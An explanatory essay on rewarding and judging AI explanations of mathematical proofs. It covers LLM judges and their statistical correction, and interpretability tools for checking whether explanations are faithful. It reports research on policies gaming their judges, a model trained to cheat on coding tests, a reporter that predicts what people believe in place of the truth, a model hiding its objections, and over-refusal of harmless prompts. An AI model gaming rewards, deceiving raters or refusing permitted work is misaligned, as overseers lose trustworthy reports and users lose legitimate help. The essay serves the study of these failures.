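|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, mostly school competitions | 334 | 75 | 87.9% |
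| PutnamBench, university competitions | 1,468 | 811 | 57.2% |

Four Olympiad proofs by another AI system also shrank by between 44% and 54%.

Most of the proofs ran faster afterwards, often because the model had removed steps that did nothing. But some became much slower because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a short command to try every case. Such a command is quick to read but doesn't explain why the theorem holds. When Gu and colleagues minimised a measure of running time instead, the slow proofs disappeared and proofs still became considerably shorter.

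The paper didn't test whether people understood the short proofs better. The reward gives no credit for comments, and it can penalise intermediate claims that help a reader follow the argument.

### Judging proofs by Mathlib's standards

Besides looking for brevity, Mathlib's reviewers send back proofs that compile but repeat existing results, break naming conventions or prove a statement too narrow to reuse. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested whether language models can recognise the versions of a proof that satisfy these reviewers.

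The test uses 218 pairs of proofs from Mathlib's records. Each pair contains the first version that a contributor submitted and the revised version that reviewers accepted. A model scores each version separately from 1 to 10 on five qualities:

- library leverage, or how well the proof uses existing results
- automation fit, or whether it uses suitable automatic tools
- structural clarity
- statement quality
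- Mathlib conventions

The model can search the library as it stood when the contributor submitted the proof, and ProofJudge combines the five scores into one. It agrees with the reviewers if it gives the accepted version the higher score. Caldwell tested six models, and this table shows what each would cost for the 10,000 comparisons that might cost $3 million from experts:

| Judge | Agreement with reviewers | Cost of 10,000 pairs |
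|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 80.8% | $13,920 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.2% | $1,860 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 70.2% | $1,400 |
| Inkling Small | 69.3% | $1,260 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 68.7% | $1,360 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.5% | $290 |

Guessing would give 50%, so all six models' judgements partly track what reviewers value. In one pair, the contributor's first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version cited that result in one line. Every judge scored the first version lower every time, and the judge Caldwell describes had found the existing result by searching the library.

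Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage, because Caldwell also used it to choose which revisions to include. When Caldwell reran a judge, between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts changed. Developers could average several runs, but this would cost more and wouldn't remove any consistent bias. Caldwell suggests using the scores as a reward for reinforcement learning but hasn't tried it.

### Four scores for Euclid's theorem

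These methods reward different things, and only the original prover-verifier game has a direct test on people:

| Method | What earns a high score | Human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prover-verifier game | A correct solution that convinces a small model | People judged solutions in 45 seconds |
| Decoupled game | A convincing rewrite that keeps a correct answer | None |
| ProofOptimizer | A valid Lean proof with fewer tokens | None |
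| ProofJudge | A proof that suits Mathlib | Reviewers' past decisions |

Euclid's theorem shows how far these scores can differ from what a student needs. A small verifier might favour the full version of the main step, because the remark about remainders helps it check the claim. A translator could turn the short version into the full one, as long as it kept the conclusion. ProofOptimizer would favour whichever valid Lean proof was shortest. ProofJudge would probably favour a single line citing Euclid's theorem, which is already in Mathlib. That line suits a Lean programmer who needs the theorem in a larger proof, but it doesn't explain to a student why there are infinitely many primes.

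A student may also need a picture, an example or a warning about 30,031. None of these methods takes into account what the reader already knows, so they work better as checks on particular qualities than as complete measures of how good an explanation is.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

Developers can use a small set of human judgements to estimate how often a model judge is wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a correction based on two numbers. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good texts that the judge accepts. Specificity, q₀, is the share of bad texts that it rejects. If the judge accepts a share p of new texts, the estimated share that people would call good is

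(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Suppose a model judge accepts 90% of the explanations that people call clear, rejects 70% of those they call unclear, and accepts 54% of a new batch. The formula gives (0.54 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.4, so probably only 40% of the batch is clear.

The precision of the estimate depends on how many explanations people have labelled. Lee and colleagues give an example with the same error rates in which about 200 labels produce an uncertainty interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the judge in that example accepts only 30% of the new texts, the share it would accept if all of them were bad, so the estimate can't go any lower. In the example where the judge accepts 54%, 200 labels split evenly between clear and unclear explanations would leave a 95% interval from about 30% to 50%, even with a huge batch of new texts. Halving its width would take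 about 800 labels.

This correction helps show whether training has worked, but it doesn't improve the reward. It applies the same shift and stretch to every score, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. If the judge overrates a long, empty explanation, the correction won't lower that explanation's rank.

Correcting a judge's scores separately for particular kinds of text can change how it ranks them. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies this approach to comparisons, correcting for biases towards answers that are longer, in a certain position or from the judge's own family of models. For example, if the judge is 80% sure that people will prefer the longer of two explanations, but in similar cases they do so only 60% of the time, its confidence should fall to 60%. The method reduced such errors and improved predictions on several sets of preferences. This is promising for training,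 though the model being trained can still exploit a bias that the correction misses.

### When the correction stops working

A model judge can fit its human labels too closely. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge whose instructions were tuned until it matched human labels exactly on 80% of the software projects in a small subset. On the full set, it matched them on 51.9%. Developers should therefore test a judge on labels they didn't use to tune it.

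The formula also assumes that the judge's error rates for good and bad texts are the same on new texts as on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the correction still works when the share of good texts changes. Training can easily break this assumption. Suppose 40% of the explanations are clear both before and after training, but the unclear ones now sound better, so the judge rejects only 40% of them instead of 70%. It accepts 72% of the batch, and the old correction turns that into an estimate of 70% clear, which the developer would see as a 30-point improvement even though clarity hasn't changed.

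Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies this problem when people use one correction to compare two models. The denominator in the formula, q₁ + q₀ − 1, measures how well the judge separates good answers from bad ones. On biology questions, it was 0.38 when Mistral Large judged one model's answers and only 0.09 when it judged another's. In one such comparison, the shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was more accurate. Because the formula divides by the denominator, a one-point error in the acceptance rate becomes an error of about 11 points when the denominator is 0.09. Fiedler recommends checking the judge separately on each model before sharing a correction.

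In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) observed a judge's error rate change during training. Wang trained two small policies on grade-school maths problems, with the approval of fixed judges as the reward. For a policy with 0.5 billion parameters and a judge with 3 billion, the share of answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The judge accepted 27% of wrong answers before training and 86% later. By then it was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, although Wang had calibrated it on the policy's answers at the start.

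A judge with 7 billion parameters was harder to fool, but the share of the same policy's wrong answers that it accepted still rose from 16% to 47%. It accepted one wrong solution in which the larger policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. These policies were tiny, and Wang used no KL penalty, so the numbers may not hold for larger systems. The prover-verifier game is meant to prevent this kind of failure by retraining the verifier on the solutions that fooled it.

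Using several judges may not help if they share a weakness. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a policy can learn to refuse consistently where its judges share only a doubt, and that a jury of models doesn't prevent this. Similarly, if every judge slightly underrated proofs with drawings, a policy might stop drawing altogether.

Judges that reason before giving a score may be harder to exploit. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies trained with such judges kept improving according to a stronger judge, while policies trained with judges that didn't reason learned to exploit those judges. But the stronger judge was also a model, so people might not have seen the same improvement.

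As with a reward model, the safest approach is to keep collecting human labels for explanations from the latest version of the policy. In the example above, a developer could notice the change with about 85 labels. If 60% of the new explanations are unclear, that sample would include about 50 unclear ones, enough to see that the judge now rejects 40% of them instead of 70%. The developer could then retrain the judge or stop training the policy.

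## What the explanation says and what the model represents internally

Suppose a student asks a model whether 30,031 is prime. The model answers that it isn't, because trying the primes in order eventually leads to 59, and 59 × 509 = 30,031. The student now knows why the answer is right, but the model may not have tried any primes. The number is a standard example in discussions of Euclid's proof, so the model may have learned its factors from text and described a search because that makes a better explanation.

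The difference matters if the student is deciding whether to trust the model's answer about 30,683, which equals 61 × 503. A model that works through the primes needs only one more division to reach 61, but one that remembers famous examples might get this number wrong.

Similarly, a research proof can explain completely why a theorem holds without showing how the model found it, and the decoupled translator may even use a different argument when it rewrites the proof. To reward faithfulness, a developer needs evidence from outside the text, such as the model's behaviour on related problems or its internal activity.

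### Honest reports and believable ones

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each proposed plan, and people approve the plans whose forecasts look good. But a forecast also looks good if a thief will replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To forecast the picture correctly in those cases, the predictor must somehow represent the theft. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault.

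The developers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases. A direct translator finds the predictor's internal representation of the diamond's location and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the forecast picture would believe and gives that as its answer. The two disagree only when the picture would fool people, which is when the developers most need an accurate answer.

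The same could happen if a developer trains a model to say whether each lemma in its proofs is true. Suppose the training data has 1,000 such questions, the model represents the right answer to all of them, and raters label 960 correctly. A model that reports what it represents matches the raters' labels 960 times, while one that predicts what raters believe matches all 1,000, so training favours the second. If the developer removes the 40 questions that the raters got wrong, both models match all 960 remaining labels, and the reward favours neither.

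Christiano and colleagues try to break the tie by proposing ways to favour the direct translator and then looking for a case in which each one fails:

- The person who planned the tampering could label the answers, because they know more than someone watching the camera. But a reporter could learn to simulate the best-informed person and still miss a trick that no person understands.
- Developers could penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the dictionary could be the longer of the two if the predictor represents the world very differently from people.
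- Developers could penalise slow reporters, since a translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. But with a very large predictor, looking up the answer could take longer than simulating a person.
- Raters could compare answers about nearly identical situations and penalise contradictions. But a reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could exploit this by using the internal state as a source of randomness to choose among stories consistent with the picture. Its answers would vary more without being more honest.

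These counterexamples show that training could produce a human simulator, but they don't show that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues reject any method that fails in even one plausible case, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. They say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. The starting model probably matters a lot. If honest answers and believable ones earn the same reward, the reward doesn't clearly favor changing a mostly honest model. It does favor change when the data contains raters' mistakes, and Wen and colleagues' experiment suggests it might contain many.

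In mathematics, developers can use Lean to correct some of those mistakes. If they correct 30 of the 40 wrong labels, the model that reports what it represents matches 990 labels and the model that predicts raters' beliefs matches 970, so training now favours the honest model. A model could learn to predict Lean's results instead, but that would be just as useful to someone who wants to know whether a lemma is true.

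But Lean can't check whether the model found 59 by trying primes or by remembering the example, and raters don't know either. So the argument is strongest for faithfulness. One possible solution is to get the labels from the model itself.

### Rewarding explanations that predict behaviour

Asking about 30,683 tests simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour on related inputs from its explanation. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, June 2026) turned this into a reward. A model explains how it handles a certain kind of request and, separately, responds to an actual request of that kind. It doesn't see the explanation when it responds, or the response when it explains. The reward is high if the explanation predicts the response. Developers can use reinforcement learning to change the explanations to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the explanations,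 or both.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a model to produce flips of 100 imaginary coins, each with a name and its own probability of heads between 0.1 and 0.9. For half of the coins, they also trained the model to state that probability. For the other half, the model learned only from examples of flips. It could imitate these coins well but couldn't state their probabilities.

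The researchers then rewarded the model's descriptions of 40 of the coins it couldn't describe. If the model says that a coin lands heads with probability p and its own flips contain h heads and t tails, the reward is

h log p + t log(1 − p).

For seven heads and three tails, a stated probability of 0.7 earns a reward of −6.1, while 0.5 earns −6.9 and 0.9 earns −7.6. The model therefore earns the most reward when its explanation describes what it actually does. A model whose explanations matched what people expect, such as that most coins are fair, would lose reward on every biased coin.

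Pres and colleagues used R² to measure how well the stated probabilities agreed with the model's own flips. R² is 1 for perfect agreement and negative if stating the average for every coin would have been better. It rose from −0.23 to 0.65 for the 40 coins, and from 0.24 to 0.64 for ten coins that the researchers had left out of this training. The second result was about as good as the 0.62 achieved by a model that had learned the true probabilities of the other 90 coins directly.

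The other experiment used rules about refusing requests. Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, explained in two or three sentences how it handled requests such as those for hate speech. A jury of language-model judges with different ethical outlooks then scored whether its responses followed the rule. Using judges with different outlooks helps because they are likely to disagree about what a vague rule requires.

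To test the trained explanations, the researchers had another model, Gemini, write requests that Llama should refuse or accept under its own rule. Before training, Llama refused 36% of the requests it should have refused. After the researchers trained its explanations, it refused 92% of such requests and accepted 99% of the requests it should have accepted.

They also asked Gemini to predict Llama's responses to 400 borderline requests, with and without the explanation. If A is the share of correct predictions, the normalised gain is

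(A with − A without) / (1 − A without).

The gain is the share of Gemini's prediction errors that the explanation removes. For example, it would be 0.75 if Gemini predicted 60% of responses correctly without the explanation and 90% with it. Training the explanations raised the gain from −0.09 to 0.81. Training the behaviour instead reduced the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful responses from 15% to 0.5%, but the gain fell to −0.29, and Llama refused 10% of ordinary harmless prompts instead of 1%. Training both gave a gain of 0.66 and a success rate of 3.5% for attempts to obtain harmful responses.

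Pres and colleagues found that the model often settled on a vague principle like "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour and predicts very little. To stop it from earning rewards this way, they asked for specific conditions in each rule and added other rewards and penalties. The method still worked less well on a more permissive model, which refused so rarely that the judges had few refusals to test its rules against. Testing mathematical explanations would similarly require problems the model gets wrong as well as ones it gets right. If a model gets every test problem right, "I check each step carefully" predicts its answers as well as a detailed account does.

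The experiment has two other limits. All the readers were language models, so nobody knows whether people could use the rules as well as Gemini did. An explanation can also predict behaviour without describing its cause. If a model said it searched for a number's factors but had actually memorised them for every number under 100,000, a student who tested it on 30,683 would see the predicted behaviour and wrongly conclude that the explanation was faithful. Testing larger numbers would help, but the developer would have to think of doing that.

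### Training a model to explain its own computations

Researchers can find causes that behaviour doesn't reveal by changing the model's input or its internal activity and seeing what happens. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for every token. Patterns in these numbers, called internal representations, encode information the model uses, such as that a word names a city.

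In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran many such experiments and trained models to state the results. The models learned three kinds of task from correct answers, not through reinforcement learning.

For one task, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice question. They ran the model with and without the hint, then trained a copy of the model to predict whether removing the hint would change the answer, and to what. In a mathematics lesson, the hint might be a student's wrong guess. If the model's derivation ends at that guess only because the student mentioned it, a faithful explanation has to include that fact, even if the derivation looks good.

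For another task, they replaced part of the model's internal activity, a method called activation patching. For example, while the model was completing "Paris is the capital of", they inserted activity from "Rome is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed to Italy. The trained copy had to predict the outcome from the inserted activity and a description of where they inserted it.

This table shows how often the predictions about one model, Qwen3-8B, were completely right:

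| Task | Copy of the same model | Llama 3.1 8B, also trained | Same model, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Replacing internal activity | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |

The untrained model was especially bad at reporting the influence of hints. It said in only 8.6% of cases that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint would change the answer about half the time. So asking a model why it gave an answer may be nearly useless without this kind of training, at least for a model of this size.

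The remaining task was to describe what a particular pattern of internal activity represents. If a pattern is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". A language-model judge scored the descriptions out of 100. A copy of Llama 3.1 8B, trained to describe the original's patterns, scored 76.2, and Qwen3-8B scored 70.3 after the same training. The copy also learned faster, reaching 71% of its final score with 0.8% of the training examples, while Qwen3-8B reached 35%.

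Li and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own internals, meaning that they can learn to explain themselves better than other models can. But on the description task, the slightly older Llama 3 8B explained Llama 3.1 8B as well as the copy did, with a score of 77.0, so similar representations may be enough. A result with a larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model supports this. Its score for describing complete snapshots of the small model's activity, instead of single patterns, rose from 12.6 to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a way to convert that activity into the large model's format. The copy scored 49.7.

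The explanations can also be wrong because the training answers are wrong. Automatic methods produced the pattern descriptions used as training answers, and the trained copy's descriptions sometimes predicted the patterns' activity better. Answers about hints and replaced activity are more reliable because the researchers ran those experiments. Li and colleagues recommend checking explanations against such experiments whenever the stakes are high.

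These labels don't depend on any rater's opinion, so they respond directly to the latent-knowledge argument. But the trained models answered narrow questions in short, fixed formats. Explaining how a model found a proof would require thousands of such answers, and someone would have to select the few that a mathematician could use.

### Two accounts of what training changes

Li and colleagues left the original model unchanged and trained only its copy. Ordinary feedback training changes the model that solves the problems. It could teach that model to put its existing problem-solving into better words, or it could change how the model solves problems by shifting the representations it uses to solve them.

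If training only teaches the model to put its existing representations into words, it should make the same mistakes as before when nobody asks for an explanation. If training also changes the representations, the model's answers may change too. Its explanations could then become more faithful because it uses methods that are easier to describe. That could be an improvement, but the model could also lose methods that work well and are hard to put into words. Pres and colleagues mention this loss as a possible drawback of Self-CTRL.

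Self-CTRL itself provides some evidence of a shift. Llama complied with fewer harmful requests even when the researchers trained only its explanations and added a penalty to keep its behaviour the same. The effect was smaller than when they trained its behaviour directly, but it suggests that training the explanations changed more than their wording.

Comparing internal representations before and after training is a more direct test. In July, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool that makes this easier. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to say, now or later. For each layer, they calculate

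J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h,

where h is the activity at that layer and h_final is the activity at the last layer, for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in h would change h_final, and the average covers 1,000 texts. Multiplying the activity by J and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words.

For example, the researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which was in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step like this, similar replacements produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

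The lens can also show the order of a calculation. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21 reached the top of the list first, then 42, then 49. If the model explained its answer with those steps in that order, the explanation would match what happened inside it. This case is much simpler than a research proof, but it shows that researchers can sometimes test directly whether an explanation is faithful.

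Some information affects a model's behaviour without being available for it to report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width. The model broke its lines in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. Replacing any representations of lengths in the forties with representations of lengths in the sixties had no effect on the line breaks. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and the model answered 46. The same replacement changed its answer to 65.

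Asking a model for an explanation can cause it to form a representation that it didn't use for the original task. The number 46 may be accurate, but it didn't determine the line break. Similarly, a model that produced a proof step automatically might work out a sensible reason for it only when asked.

Explanations can omit even information that the model represents in a form it could report. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of options, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then started its answer with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens, yet in 88% of cases the model argued for that option without voicing an objection, so a rater would have seen only the argument.

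"BUT" appeared much less strongly in an earlier version of the model, from before the company trained it to act as an assistant. The versions also differed when a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the finished model was still reading the message, its lens showed words like "unsafe" and "dangerous", whereas the earlier version's lens showed words like "pain" at the same point. Both versions then gave similar answers, so their text alone would not have revealed this change. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from raters' judgements, because turning a raw language model into an assistant involves several kinds of training.

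Another comparison separates the stages. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. They gave it 40 ordinary coding requests and counted words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" in the lens as it began to answer:

| Stage of training | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| Before any training about cheating | Essentially none |
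| After reading documents about cheating | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | More |
| After safety training with human feedback | Fewer, but still present |

This comparison comes closer than the others to a before-and-after measurement of feedback training, and it suggests that such training can change what a model represents. But the feedback was about safety, not clarity, and the word counts don't show whether the model solved problems differently.

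The strongest evidence for a shift comes from an experiment without raters. The researchers took 10,000 unfinished tasks, interrupted Haiku 4.5 partway through each, and trained it to give thoughtful answers about which principles it should consider. They never trained it to behave differently in the tasks themselves. They then tested its honesty without interrupting it. In one test, it had to report on work in which an AI had invented a software bug. In the other, it played a professional role with hidden instructions to deceive the user. Lower scores mean less dishonesty:

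| Test | Before training | After training | After training, with ethics-related concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented software bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

Training the model on what it would say if asked also changed its behavior when nobody asked. After the training, words like "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens, and suppressing these concepts removed most of the improvement in the first test and about half in the second. The second result is less clear because suppressing them also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48.

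Training on mathematical explanations could plausibly have a similar effect. A model that learns to describe how a theorem depends on a key idea may begin to use that idea when it solves problems. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because the experiment concerned honesty and the model learned by imitating written reflections, not from rewards. None of these experiments compares a model's problem-solving before and after raters reward its explanations. A developer could make this comparison with the lens by giving the model problems like (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and asking only for answers. If the intermediate results 21 and 42 still appeared in the same layers after training, and replacing them still changed the answer in the same way, that would support the idea of a separate translation skill. The developer should also test a model that had received the same amount of unrelated training,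 since any training may change the representations a little.

The lens has weaknesses that could affect such a comparison. It captures the reportable part of the model's activity only approximately, some of its word lists make no sense to people, and it doesn't show how the listed concepts are related. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* includes a small reproduction on an openly available model.

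Feedback on explanations can also change the reasoning that many models write before their final answer. In the basic form of GRPO, a reward for the final text also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. Even if developers exclude the reasoning from the update, its style may still change because the same weights produce both kinds of text. Written reasoning can help a model reach its answer. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the concepts that the lens finds, Sonnet 4.5 lost much less accuracy on school maths problems if it could write out its steps. If training makes the reasoning tidier, the steps could become easier to read but correspond less closely to how the model reaches its answer. Developers who rely on the reasoning to check a model should therefore test it again after training the explanations.

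### Concepts without words

A faithful explanation also needs words for the concepts the model uses. Christiano and colleagues describe a predictor that represents what is at every point in space, while people want to know whether a diamond is in a vault. This translation is easy, because a program can check each point inside the vault. But they worry that some models will represent the world in ways that have no short translation, or that don't correspond to any concept people would recognise.

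Chess offers some evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts. AlphaZero mastered the game by playing against itself, without human supervision, so its concepts need not be limited to those in chess books. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seemed to go beyond human knowledge and chose positions that exemplified them. Four top grandmasters got better at solving those positions.

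This shows that a concept can be new to experts and still learnable. But the study included only four grandmasters, all among the best players in the world, so an ordinary player might learn nothing from the same positions. Solving more positions also doesn't prove that the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's concept. They could have found their own way of recognising the right moves, just as a model can give the right answer for a different reason from the one in its explanation.

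Language models learn from human writing, so they probably share more of our concepts than AlphaZero does. The quasi-Riemann proof, for instance, combined ideas that experts already knew. But researchers would have trouble finding a new idea with the J-lens, because it only shows concepts that fit into a single token. Even a familiar phrase like "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. The central idea of the quasi-Riemann proof, objects that are highly divisible but limited in size, would be even harder to recognise in a list of single words.

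If raters avoid unfamiliar methods, training could also discourage a model from introducing new concepts. A model could make a new concept easier to accept by presenting it through examples, as the chess researchers did with positions. For example, mathematicians could study some objects that have a new property and some that don't, then try to sort a fresh set. Sorting it correctly would show they had learned to recognise the property, even if it had no name.
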